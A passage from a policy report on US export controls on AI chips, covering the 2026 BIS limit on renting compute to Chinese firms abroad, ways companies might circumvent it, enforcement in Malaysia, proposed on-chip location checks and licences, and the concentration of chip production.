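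"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power. According to Morrison Foerster, an operator has to add up the computing it provides in a single data centre or across *linked data centres*, which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites in different cities can therefore count as one. The cluster reporting requirement in the 2023 federal order had no such provision. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

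The limit also applies to chips that are already in place. US export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. A data centre in Thailand that starts renting to a Chinese company above the limit can therefore need a licence, even if no chip has moved and the operator took no part in the original export. The limit also covers chips built into foreign-made servers, because the rule lacks the exemption that US rules often give foreign products with only a small share of American content.

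Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The penalty BIS names for continuing without one is "future export restrictions". Operators that plan to buy more Nvidia chips have good reason to fear this, but the threat is weaker for those that expect to buy none, at least until their machines wear out.

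The rental limit exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people, because BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security. This matters most for companies like ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations. The exemption is also the only part of the limit that depends on what a job does, which makes it the hardest to check from outside. Suppose ByteDance ran recommendations on all 36,000 chips in its reported Malaysian deal and then moved 5% of them to language models. Those 1,800 chips would be six times the limit, but the site's power use would hardly change. The operator would have to rely on the customer's word, inspect the software, or keep the exempt work on separate machines.

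Under the other requirement, the *five-country licence*, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, provided the shipments are reported. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

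An American company can need a licence under one requirement but not the other. Oracle, for example, can bring chips to its site in Johor without the five-country licence if it meets the reporting condition, but needs a licence to keep renting more than 12 million TPP there to ByteDance for anything other than recommendations.

### How much computing 12 million TPP allows

A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The newer B200, at about 2,500 trillion, scores about 40,000. The limit therefore allows

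12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 758 H100s, or 12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 B200s

All the reported deals with known chip counts are well above the limit. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia come to about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the limit. Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan come to 50 times the limit, and ByteDance's 36,000 come to 120 times.

TPP measures the rate of computing rather than the total, so a Chinese company can stay below the limit and train for as long as it likes. A limit of 12 million TPP allows a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 sixteen-bit operations a second, whichever chip the company rents. The table shows how long some training runs would take at the 50% utilisation that the European Commission uses in its examples, and at the roughly 11% that Beam seems to have achieved.

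| Run | Total FLOP | Time at 50% | Time at 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 5 × 10^23 | 15 days | 10 weeks |
| Beam, pretraining | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.4 months | 15 months |
| EU systemic-risk threshold | 10^25 | 10 months | 3.8 years |
| California and New York threshold | 10^26 | 8.5 years | 38 years |

The limit rules out frontier training at a single site, because a run would take eight years. It is much less of an obstacle to training a model like Beam. Stanford's Marin run, of similar size, uses 792 chips for about three months, so 300 comparable chips would need about eight months. That is slow for a company racing its competitors, but a developer with no better option might accept it. The chips would also be enough to fine-tune an existing model or run several copies of one for customers.

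The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, set a similar limit for a different group. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule aimed to keep a middle tier of countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it put at 10^26 FLOP. The rule would also have controlled the weights of some advanced closed models, as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set out. The government never enforced it, and the November rule formally repeals most of it, including the control on weights. A Chinese company that trains a model abroad, under the limit or with a licence, can therefore take the weights home on a hard drive without a licence for the weights themselves.

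### Sending the job to another country

The rental limit removes much of the incentive behind the overseas renting of 2024 and 2025. A Chinese developer that moves a job from Johor to Frankfurt or Nairobi faces the same limit because it is still a Chinese company. In the inequality G + R > M, R is therefore zero for a move from one foreign country to another, unless enforcement is weaker in the destination.

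The five-country licence gives operators a reason to put chips in other countries. A Singaporean company that wants to build an AI data centre without waiting for US approval could choose a sixth country in the region and serve the same customers from there, since the extra distance hardly matters for most jobs. BIS anticipated this and can add countries, but each addition would come after investors had begun to build. The rental limit would still apply to the new site, so the move would mainly benefit operators with no large Chinese customers and those who planned to ignore the limit.

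Chinese companies now have their clearest legal route to a large cluster in the United States. An American data centre needs no licence to rent chips to Alibaba, because the rental involves no export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Tan said Chinese companies had avoided this option because of the American government's power to collect intelligence at home, and that power has not changed. Washington might even prefer that they train in Texas rather than Johor, because American officials can demand the records. But the computing would help a Chinese developer just as much in either place. The 2024 know-your-customer proposal would have covered these rentals, and the Remote Access Security Act might give BIS the authority to restrict them.

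### Spreading the job over unlinked sites

A developer could also rent up to the limit from several unrelated providers. At 50% utilisation, 100 days on 12 million TPP yields about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP in that time would need about three such sites, and one of 10^26 would need about 31. Methods like DiLoCo make it possible to train across sites, with some loss of efficiency. If that loss grows as Epoch AI has estimated, the two runs would need about four and 70 sites. At Beam's utilisation, the numbers would be more than four times as high.

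BIS or a court would have to decide whether such sites are "linked". The definition fits a cloud company that balances work among its own data centres. It fits less well when two competing operators, unaware of each other's part, each rent a few racks to the same customer, whose software passes updates between them. The job then behaves like a single system, although the data centres are run separately. Even if BIS counts them as linked, each operator sees only its own share of the job, and the licence requirement depends on what the operator knows.

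Four rentals of this kind would be hard to notice. At the 1.3 kilowatts per chip used earlier, 758 H100s draw about one megawatt, a hundredth of the size at which Epoch AI can reliably find a data centre. Seventy such rentals would involve dozens of providers and many people who might reveal them. The method also doesn't work for Chinese industry as a whole. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million H100-equivalents rented abroad would fill about 1,350 allowances, while Richardson and colleagues counted only 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, including planned ones.

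So the limit is fairly easy to get around for training one model with around 10^25 FLOP, but very hard for frontier training or for all the compute that Chinese customers rent.

### Using another company's name

The Chinese developer flew engineers to Malaysia with hard drives and rented computing capacity there through a local firm with an offshore parent, so on paper the customer was not Chinese. BIS requires data centres and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership or control by people in the embargoed countries. A check of the local company register would have traced ownership only as far as the offshore parent, but an operator that asked who was paying, or where the engineers came from, would soon have learned more.

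The licence requirement applies when a company has "knowledge" of the Chinese customer. US export regulations define that word broadly to include awareness of a high probability, and a company that deliberately avoids the facts can also be found to have knowledge. An operator that asked reasonable questions and received false answers could still avoid liability. A stricter standard that held operators liable regardless of what they knew would catch more front companies, but it would also make renting to any unfamiliar foreign customer risky, and some providers would refuse.

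A company can also change its nationality by actually relocating. A start-up that moved its headquarters and parent company from Shanghai to Singapore would seem to fall outside the definition, even if its owners remained Chinese. The due-diligence duty covers ownership and control, but the licence requirement, as BIS describes it, depends on where a company is headquartered. For a small company whose main need is chips, moving could be worth the legal fees. It would be much harder for ByteDance or Alibaba, which have most of their staff and customers in China.

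### Using other chips

The rule also covers some chips designed and made outside the United States. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of its *foreign direct product rule* for advanced computing, which treats certain items made abroad with American technology as subject to American control. Almost all advanced chips come from factories that depend on such technology, so a developer can't avoid the rule simply by using chips from a non-American designer.

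Chips made in China, such as Huawei's, are the main alternative. A Malaysian operator that filled a hall with them would not need Nvidia's goodwill and so would have little to fear from future export restrictions. But BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could itself break US export controls. Chinese companies also want these chips at home. ChinaTalk counted only about 904,000 H100-equivalents of domestically made chips in China, fewer than Chinese companies rented abroad.

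Smuggling chips for use at home is the alternative to renting computing abroad. Stricter checks on smuggling probably pushed some developers to rent, so if renting now becomes harder too, some may return to smuggling. The five-country licence seems designed with that in mind.

### Did BIS have the authority?

Critics object that BIS regulates the movement of goods, and remote access does not move any. Gear Live relays this argument from an attorney quoted by Tom's Hardware. BIS opinions from 2009 and 2014 support it. So does the fact that the House passed a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

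The rule's drafters seem to have prepared for this. They required a licence for the chip, based on what its buyer will do with it, rather than for the login, and BIS has long used controls on end use. Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows the old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it. The argument is stronger for new shipments than for chips already in a Malaysian data centre, where the only event is a new customer logging in. Even before this rule, though, the definition of an in-country transfer was broad enough to cover a change of use.

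A further obstacle to a lawsuit is that Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary court review of agency rules. The operators with the most to lose are foreign companies that depend on BIS for licences, so they may prefer to negotiate.

Morrison Foerster is more troubled by the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments with Chinese remote users, which the firm calls "significant but contestable". Operators that rented to Chinese companies in 2025 had two BIS opinions suggesting that they could. If BIS now treats some of those rentals as violations, the operators that relied on its advice will be the most exposed.

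The rule's authorship has also caused some unease. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen this happen before. This doesn't affect the legal argument much, but BIS's own staff will have to interpret terms like "linked" and issue the licences.

### Who will enforce it in Malaysia?

American officials cannot inspect a Malaysian data centre without Malaysia's help. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November that operators should comply with the rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially told it the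 requirements. According to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026), the government was still asking what the licences involved and how the rule treated data-centre services to third parties.

On 1 December Johari asked Washington for the names of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that his officials were struggling to enforce the rules because they lacked proper records of who the chip customers were. So the government with police powers over the data centres did not know who had the chips. Nvidia and its distributors have better records, and BIS will collect more through licence applications and the monthly reports of exempt companies. Sharing these records would take Washington little effort, but a list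 of importers doesn't show who is logged in to the machines, which only the operators know.

BIS has responded to doubts about foreign governments by warning that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The possible consequences it lists include import restrictions, a lower status in the export-control system and blacklisting of the companies involved. This gives Malaysia a strong reason to cooperate, at least formally. It is less clear how BIS would judge whether a country tolerates evasion when that country is asking for the data it would need.

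### Local and American operators

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne. Investors reacted badly to the rule. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that shares in MN Holdings fell by as much as 19% during trading on 17 November. A one-day fall reflects investors' fear more than actual damage, but the summary of SemiAnalysis's article reports $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, which suggests that the fear had some basis.

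The five-country licence also changes who can compete in Malaysia. An American cloud company can import chips by filing reports, while a Malaysian or Singaporean operator has to apply for a licence and wait, even if all of its customers are local banks. Customers who need capacity soon will tend to choose the American company. Supporters of the rule could correctly answer that the American company is easier for Washington to supervise, and add that a local operator whose customers raise no concerns can expect to get its licence. The strength of this reply depends on how long the licence takes.

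The short-term effect on American chip sales is probably small while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell elsewhere any chips it doesn't ship to Malaysia. The loss could grow later if data-centre operators in the region switched to Huawei, which their Chinese tenants would have good reason to encourage.

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). If Malaysia holds to that, an operator owned by neither Americans nor Malaysians could rent chips to Chinese customers legally under Malaysian law, even though American law forbids it. The operator's chip supplier would then have to decide whether to keep selling to it, and would need a licence under the rule as soon as it knew who the customers were.

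## On-chip controls: prototypes, location checks and their limits

Malaysia had to ask Washington who was importing Nvidia's chips, and some researchers and lawmakers want to get part of that information from the chips themselves. Some also want chips to stop working unless someone renews their permission to run. Engineers could build such controls into a chip, its server or its firmware (the low-level software that operates the hardware).

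| Function | What it checks or limits | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed identity | Which chip is answering, and with what firmware | In use on Nvidia's recent data-centre chips |
| Location check | Roughly where the chip is | Prototyped and tested on a few chips; Nvidia is developing a version |
| Renewable licence | Whether the chip may still run | Proposed |
| Cluster-link limit | How fast the chip exchanges data with others | Nvidia has sold chips with permanently slower links; adjustable limits are only proposed |
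| Workload record | What job the chip ran | Proposed |

Most of these proposals rely on a chip's ability to sign a message. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's chips, describes how a chip derives a signing key from a secret fused into it and a measurement of its firmware. Anyone can check the signature against a chain of certificates that ends with Nvidia. A valid signature shows which chip sent the message and that its firmware is genuine, but not where the chip is.

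### Locating a chip by the delay of its replies

A server at a known place, called a landmark, can work out how far away a chip could be by timing its answers:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back. Because the number is new, nobody can answer with an old recording.
3. The landmark measures the round-trip time, repeats the test, typically about 20 times, and keeps the fastest result.
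4. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so

greatest distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

5. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of their circles.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives an example with a landmark server in Osaka. A reply from a data centre in Tokyo takes 9.33 milliseconds for the round trip, so the chip is at most 933 kilometres from Osaka. A circle of that radius covers about 2.7 million square kilometres, seven times the area of Japan, and includes South Korea and part of North Korea but not China. If someone resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the round trip would take about 48 milliseconds, and the circle would have a radius of 4,848 kilometres and include China and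 much of the rest of Asia.

A fast reply proves that a chip is near a landmark, but a slow one proves very little about where it is. IAPS notes that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. Owners can also delay replies on purpose. A regulator would therefore have to ask owners for a reply fast enough to rule out the forbidden places, and investigate when none came.

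The speed of 200 kilometres per millisecond is an assumption. Some radio and laser links are faster than fibre, and IAPS suggests using the speed of light in a vacuum if determined owners start to exploit them. At that speed, the Tokyo reply gives a radius of about 1,400 kilometres, which just reaches Shanghai, so the regulator would need a landmark in Tokyo as well.

Distances in Southeast Asia are more convenient for location checks. If a chip in Johor replies to a landmark in Singapore in two milliseconds, it must be within 200 kilometres of the landmark, an area of about 126,000 square kilometres that includes parts of Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia. The check can't show which of the three countries the chip is in, but any reply within about 19 milliseconds would rule out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

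Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested distance checks on rented chips without using Nvidia's signing keys. They timed connections to a B200 chip from 169 probes around the world. One probe reported an impossibly fast reply, probably because its registered location was wrong. The other 168 placed the chip within 44 kilometres of the data centre its provider had named and ruled out all 11 alternative sites. The fastest reply took 0.79 milliseconds, which put the chip within 79 kilometres of that probe. An older V100 chip had fewer probes nearby, and the same method placed it only within 270 kilometres. A third test, on a machine in Sofia, used a small set of reference points. Its tightest radius was 3,168 kilometres, too wide to rule out Reykjavik.

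The number and placement of landmarks therefore determine how precise the check is. An unsigned outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, reports accuracy of about 100 kilometres with 80 landmarks in Europe, and similar precision with 450 in the United States. It recommends placing landmarks especially densely near sensitive borders, such as those between Taiwan and China and between the two Koreas.

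### Stolen keys and silent chips

A distance check is only useful if the right chip is answering. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access and specialised equipment might extract a chip's key and let another machine answer for it. They propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of by keys. Their program makes parts of the chip race each other and records the order in which they finish, which differs from chip to chip. In 480 runs on 24 H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time.

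Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which is short enough to repeat every day using almost no chip time but far longer than a network delay. An owner who ran the program 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for the chip to be 2,900 kilometres further away than it seemed. Tee and Happel acknowledge this problem. They also haven't shown that a chip's fingerprint stays the same after transport or over years of use.

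A delay check also can't locate a chip until someone installs it and connects it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the check would therefore miss a diversion during shipping or storage. This would have mattered in the case of Megaspeed, where Nvidia's auditors went looking for the company's chips in warehouses.

For such cases, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and require the owner to send those chips to an American embassy or similar office within a day or two. Nvidia's first audit of Megaspeed failed to find about 50,000 of 136,000 chips. If all the missing chips had left the country, a request for ten random chips would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

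Ordinary inspections are easier to fool than they seem. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the group replaced smuggled servers with non-working replicas with the right serial-number stickers. A signed reply from a running chip would be much harder to fake.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

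Researchers have already built a simple location check for Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the landmark servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. According to Transformer, the annual figure is based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Even $12.5 million is less than 0.3% of the value of the chips Megaspeed imported.

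Nvidia is working on its own location verification software, according to a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). The software estimates a chip's location from its delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said the estimate would be about as good as those of other internet services. Customers would choose whether to install it.

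NVIDIA has since released a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. Once a day or on request, it checks signed reports of each chip's identity and firmware, but only on the company's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The launch announcement doesn't mention a location check based on delay. Customers can group their machines by site on a dashboard, but that only records where the customer has put them. Google already tracks where its own AI chips are, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), but it doesn't have to deal with customers who want to hide them.

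The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on advanced chips exported from the United States. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version a few days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, presents the bill as part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

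The committee's text would give the Commerce Secretary one year to require a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has diverted a chip. Companies would have to report to BIS when the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be. The mechanism could be a location check, but on-site audits or company statements would also qualify, so the Act could take effect without location checks on any chip.

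Supporters disagree about whether this flexibility is good. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, likes it because companies could choose the method that suits them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, reads the text as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, not surprise ones, which gives an owner time to prepare. The deadlines are also longer than in the original bill. If the Act became law in December 2026, the basic requirement could wait until December 2027 and any stronger mechanisms until the end of 2030.

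*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate planned to add the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill in mid-November.

The chip industry has opposed the Act as impractical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, that they could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on Foster's account. The H100 prototype and the tests on rented chips are evidence that the basic technique works, but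 they don't show that it would work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners want to evade it.

### Licences that run out

A renewable licence would let the licensing authority stop a chip from working, which a location check can't do because it only gives a regulator information. The chip would store the authority's public key and use it to verify a signed licence with an expiry date or a limit on use. When the licence ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until the owner obtained another.

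In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) proposes combining time-limited licences with proof of location, so that a chip in the wrong country could not renew its licence. He also wants countries to cooperate on licensing. IAPS describes a milder version, in which a chip that can't prove its location loses only part of its capability. Both need a clock or counter that the owner can't reset, which IAPS notes is a separate security problem.

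Shorter licences give the authority more control. The run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP considered earlier would take 50,000 chips about three months. With 90-day licences, a developer could finish it without renewing. With weekly licences, the authority could stop it after about a twelfth of the work. Checking a licence's signature takes almost no time, but with licences this short, a failure in the licensing system could also shut down the same kind of chip in every hospital and bank that used it. At two dollars per chip-hour, a one-day outage would cost the owner of 10,000 chips about $480,000 in lost computing.

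### Slower links between chips

Training needs far more traffic between chips than inference does, so limiting the links between chips could restrict training without affecting most other work. IAPS cites a proposal from the research organisation RAND to slow these links. In one version, called a fixed set, a chip exchanges data quickly with a fixed group of neighbours and only slowly with any others.

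The A800 and H800, which Nvidia sold in China with slower links between chips, are the closest thing to a real test of limiting chip-to-chip bandwidth. DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, partly by writing software that made better use of the links. A skilled developer therefore has to spend some engineering time to work around a moderate limit, but can still complete a large training run.

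A developer could respond to a much stricter limit by using DiLoCo. Suppose a limit divided 10,000 chips into groups of 256, and the developer treated each group as a separate site. By the earlier estimate, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need 6.7 gigabits a second per site, or about 26 megabits per chip. Each of Beam's chips could send about 15,000 times as much between racks. If DiLoCo's losses grow as Epoch AI has estimated, training in 39 groups would need about twice as much computing as usual.

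To stop this, a limit would have to be well below 26 megabits a second and cover every route data could take off the chip. Loading the half-terabyte weights of a model like Beam into such a group would take more than ten minutes, but the group could still answer questions, which are only a few kilobytes each. So a link limit could separate training from inference only if it were far stricter than the H800's.

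### Records of what a chip did

The signed reports Nvidia's chips currently produce cover each chip's identity, firmware and driver, so a chip training a weapon-design model and one ranking videos could produce the same report.

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed recording the work chips do by having them occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory. If asked later, the developer would have to show which training run produced the snapshots and supply enough records for inspectors to verify this. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. If 1,000 of a site's 10,000 chips worked on a secret run and inspectors examined snapshots from 50 chips chosen at random, the chance of missing the run entirely would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

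Saving snapshots would add little to the checkpoints that developers already keep. Checking them could cost more, since repeating 1% of Beam's pretraining would take about 32,000 chip-hours, or roughly $65,000. The repeated run might not match the original exactly, because two chips don't always produce identical results from the same calculation. Inspectors would also need access to the training text and the weights, which are the developer's most valuable secrets.

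*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's network traffic instead. Passive splitters on the optical cables would copy the traffic, and a separate facility would check the recorded data for compliance while protecting its contents. A gateway device would remove hidden signals that someone might use to smuggle out the results of undisclosed work. The two sides would not have to trust the same processor, which would help if they were rival governments. But the design depends on the operator declaring the cluster and allowing equipment on its cables, so it would not reveal undeclared clusters.

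### Testing the controls against the four moves

Most on-chip controls apply to chips, and a developer can often move a job without moving any chips.

| Move | Location check | Renewable licence | Cluster-link limit | Workload record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the job | The chips pass | Works only if it depends on the customer | Applies equally at the new site | Shows the job, but not always the customer |
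| Splitting the job | The chips pass | Works only if someone adds up a customer's licences | Makes the run less efficient | Works only if someone combines the sites' records |
| Shipping the chips | Detects the move, or the chip goes silent | The chip stops when the licence ends | Stays with the chip | Works only if the chip still reports |
| Re-homing the company | The chips pass | Works only if someone checks ownership | No effect | No effect |

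A location check works best against smuggling. A chip moved from Malaysia to Shenzhen responds too slowly or stops responding, which gives BIS a reason to investigate. But most of the overseas computing described earlier involved no smuggling. Every chip in ByteDance's reported Malaysian deal could pass a daily location check because it was in Malaysia. The unsigned outline puts the use of cloud chips in permitted countries outside the scope of location checks.

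To find such a rental, an official needs to know who the customer is, usually from the provider's records, or what the chips are doing. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors could also compare the provider's records with the capacity it has assigned to each customer. They rate such audits as less effective and more intrusive than location checks.

Workload records could help a company prove that its use of chips is permitted. If chips could sign a record of the software they ran, ByteDance could prove that a data hall ran only recommendation software, which the rental limit exempts, without handing over its users' data. A company with something to hide would not volunteer these records, so a regulator would have to make them a condition of the licence.

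The security features that let a chip sign reports can also make it harder for providers to see what customers do. Nvidia developed them for confidential computing, which hides a customer's data from the company that owns the machine. Stronger protection would reassure a bank that rents chips abroad, but a data-centre owner would find it harder to tell what a suspicious tenant was running. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek et al., 2025) proposes a way to prove which data centre a confidential job runs in. That would help customers with data-residency duties, who often have to take a provider's word for where their work runs.

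### Remote shut-off, China and chips beyond reach

Critics compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal for encryption hardware with a built-in way for officials to read messages. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, who replies that a delay check would not reveal a chip's exact location or anything about a customer's work. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, adds that companies like Nvidia already collect more revealing data on their customers' chips.

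These replies are convincing for a check that only times a chip's response, but weaker for renewable licences, because refusing to renew a licence eventually shuts off the chip remotely. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could issue licences to smugglers, and anyone who disrupted the authority could stop chips around the world. Supporters of location checks have at times blurred the difference between the two. IAPS itself mentions remote shut-down and throttling as later steps, so buyers have some reason to worry that a harmless check will lead to remote control. A law against remote disabling could reduce that worry, but a later law could repeal it.

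Nvidia has said that its chips have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", and its fleet software can read a chip's data but not change its settings. The company has a commercial reason to insist on this. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that China's cybersecurity agency questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors and that the company denied having any.

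A compulsory check could therefore cost Nvidia sales in China, where a January 2026 rule permits some sales, and give Beijing another argument for domestic chips. IAPS replies that better tracking could make restrictions on whole countries less necessary. The five-country licence of November 2026 is one such restriction. If Malaysian operators could show that their chips had not been moved, Washington would have less reason to treat every shipment to Malaysia as a smuggling risk, although its concern about Chinese tenants would remain.

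Chips already in use are a larger gap. The Act would cover only chips exported, re-exported or transferred after the requirement starts, so it would not affect the roughly one million Nvidia chips that SemiAnalysis's estimate implies had already reached China. A firmware update could add location checks to some older chips, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. Alpay and Alpay's method needs no update and worked on a V100, a chip several generations old, but only because the host allowed it to run. Chips already in use will lose value as newer ones appear, though a ban on servicing them probably shortens their useful life more than any location check would.

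BIS also needs people to act on the results. Some checks would fail because of broken machines or bad connections, so the unsigned outline recommends repeating measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS for 2027 would fill the agency's resource gap, and they want accredited private auditors to do much of the work.

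Chips outside US control would not have to carry any of these functions. Huawei could build its own version, but Beijing would decide what it reported and to whom. For now, this weakens the controls less in other countries than in China, because a data centre in Malaysia that needs tens of thousands of advanced chips still has to buy most of them from companies that Washington can regulate.

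## What stays in place: data on chip production, data-centre sites, companies and markets

A jurisdiction's rules on the jobs run there stop applying when a job moves elsewhere, so a regulator needs to attach duties to something slower to move. The candidates are the factories that make advanced chips, the large data centres that house them, the cloud companies that own the chips, the developers that train models on them and the customers who pay for the results.

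### Who makes the chips

Nvidia and most other AI chip designers have their chips made by TSMC, whose factories are mostly in Taiwan. TSMC packages each processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast and expensive memory that other companies supply. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the smallest features on silicon. The table draws mainly on Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and TSMC's share comes from a separate Epoch AI analysis of supply constraints.

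| Step | Who does it | Most direct authority |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia's chips supply over 66% of AI computing capacity in use | United States |
| EUV machines | ASML is the only maker | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC does about 90% of advanced production | Taiwan |
| HBM | Mostly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | Nearly all AI chips go through Taiwan | Taiwan |

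The packaging figure comes from a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which explains that Epoch AI uses this concentration to trace chips. Since almost every advanced chip leaves from Taiwan, customs records show roughly which countries receive them, but not what happens after a resale. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total.

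No government controls all five steps. The United States comes closest because its foreign direct product rule covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, but it would struggle to enforce that rule against Taiwan or the Netherlands. China could also retaliate. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that China supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy and about 90% of the rare earths they need. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

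Some governments may have influence over the AI supply chain that they haven't noticed. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divided the chain into 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity, and searched 117 policy documents for each element. A third of the elements did not appear in any of the documents.

### Chinese chips and old chips

TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany. These will give more countries legal jurisdiction over chip fabrication, but one company will still run it. Chinese production is a larger threat to this concentration. Huawei made about 6% of AI chips in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, after Nvidia's official exports to China paused.

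Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much slower, so its output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Memory is Huawei's main constraint. Epoch AI thinks that half of the 1.5 million chips will use a slower kind of memory, and that only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rest depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as China could supply that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, can't buy EUV machines and probably won't be able to move beyond a 5-nanometre-class process this decade. TSMC plans to start 1.6-nanometre-class production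 by 2028.

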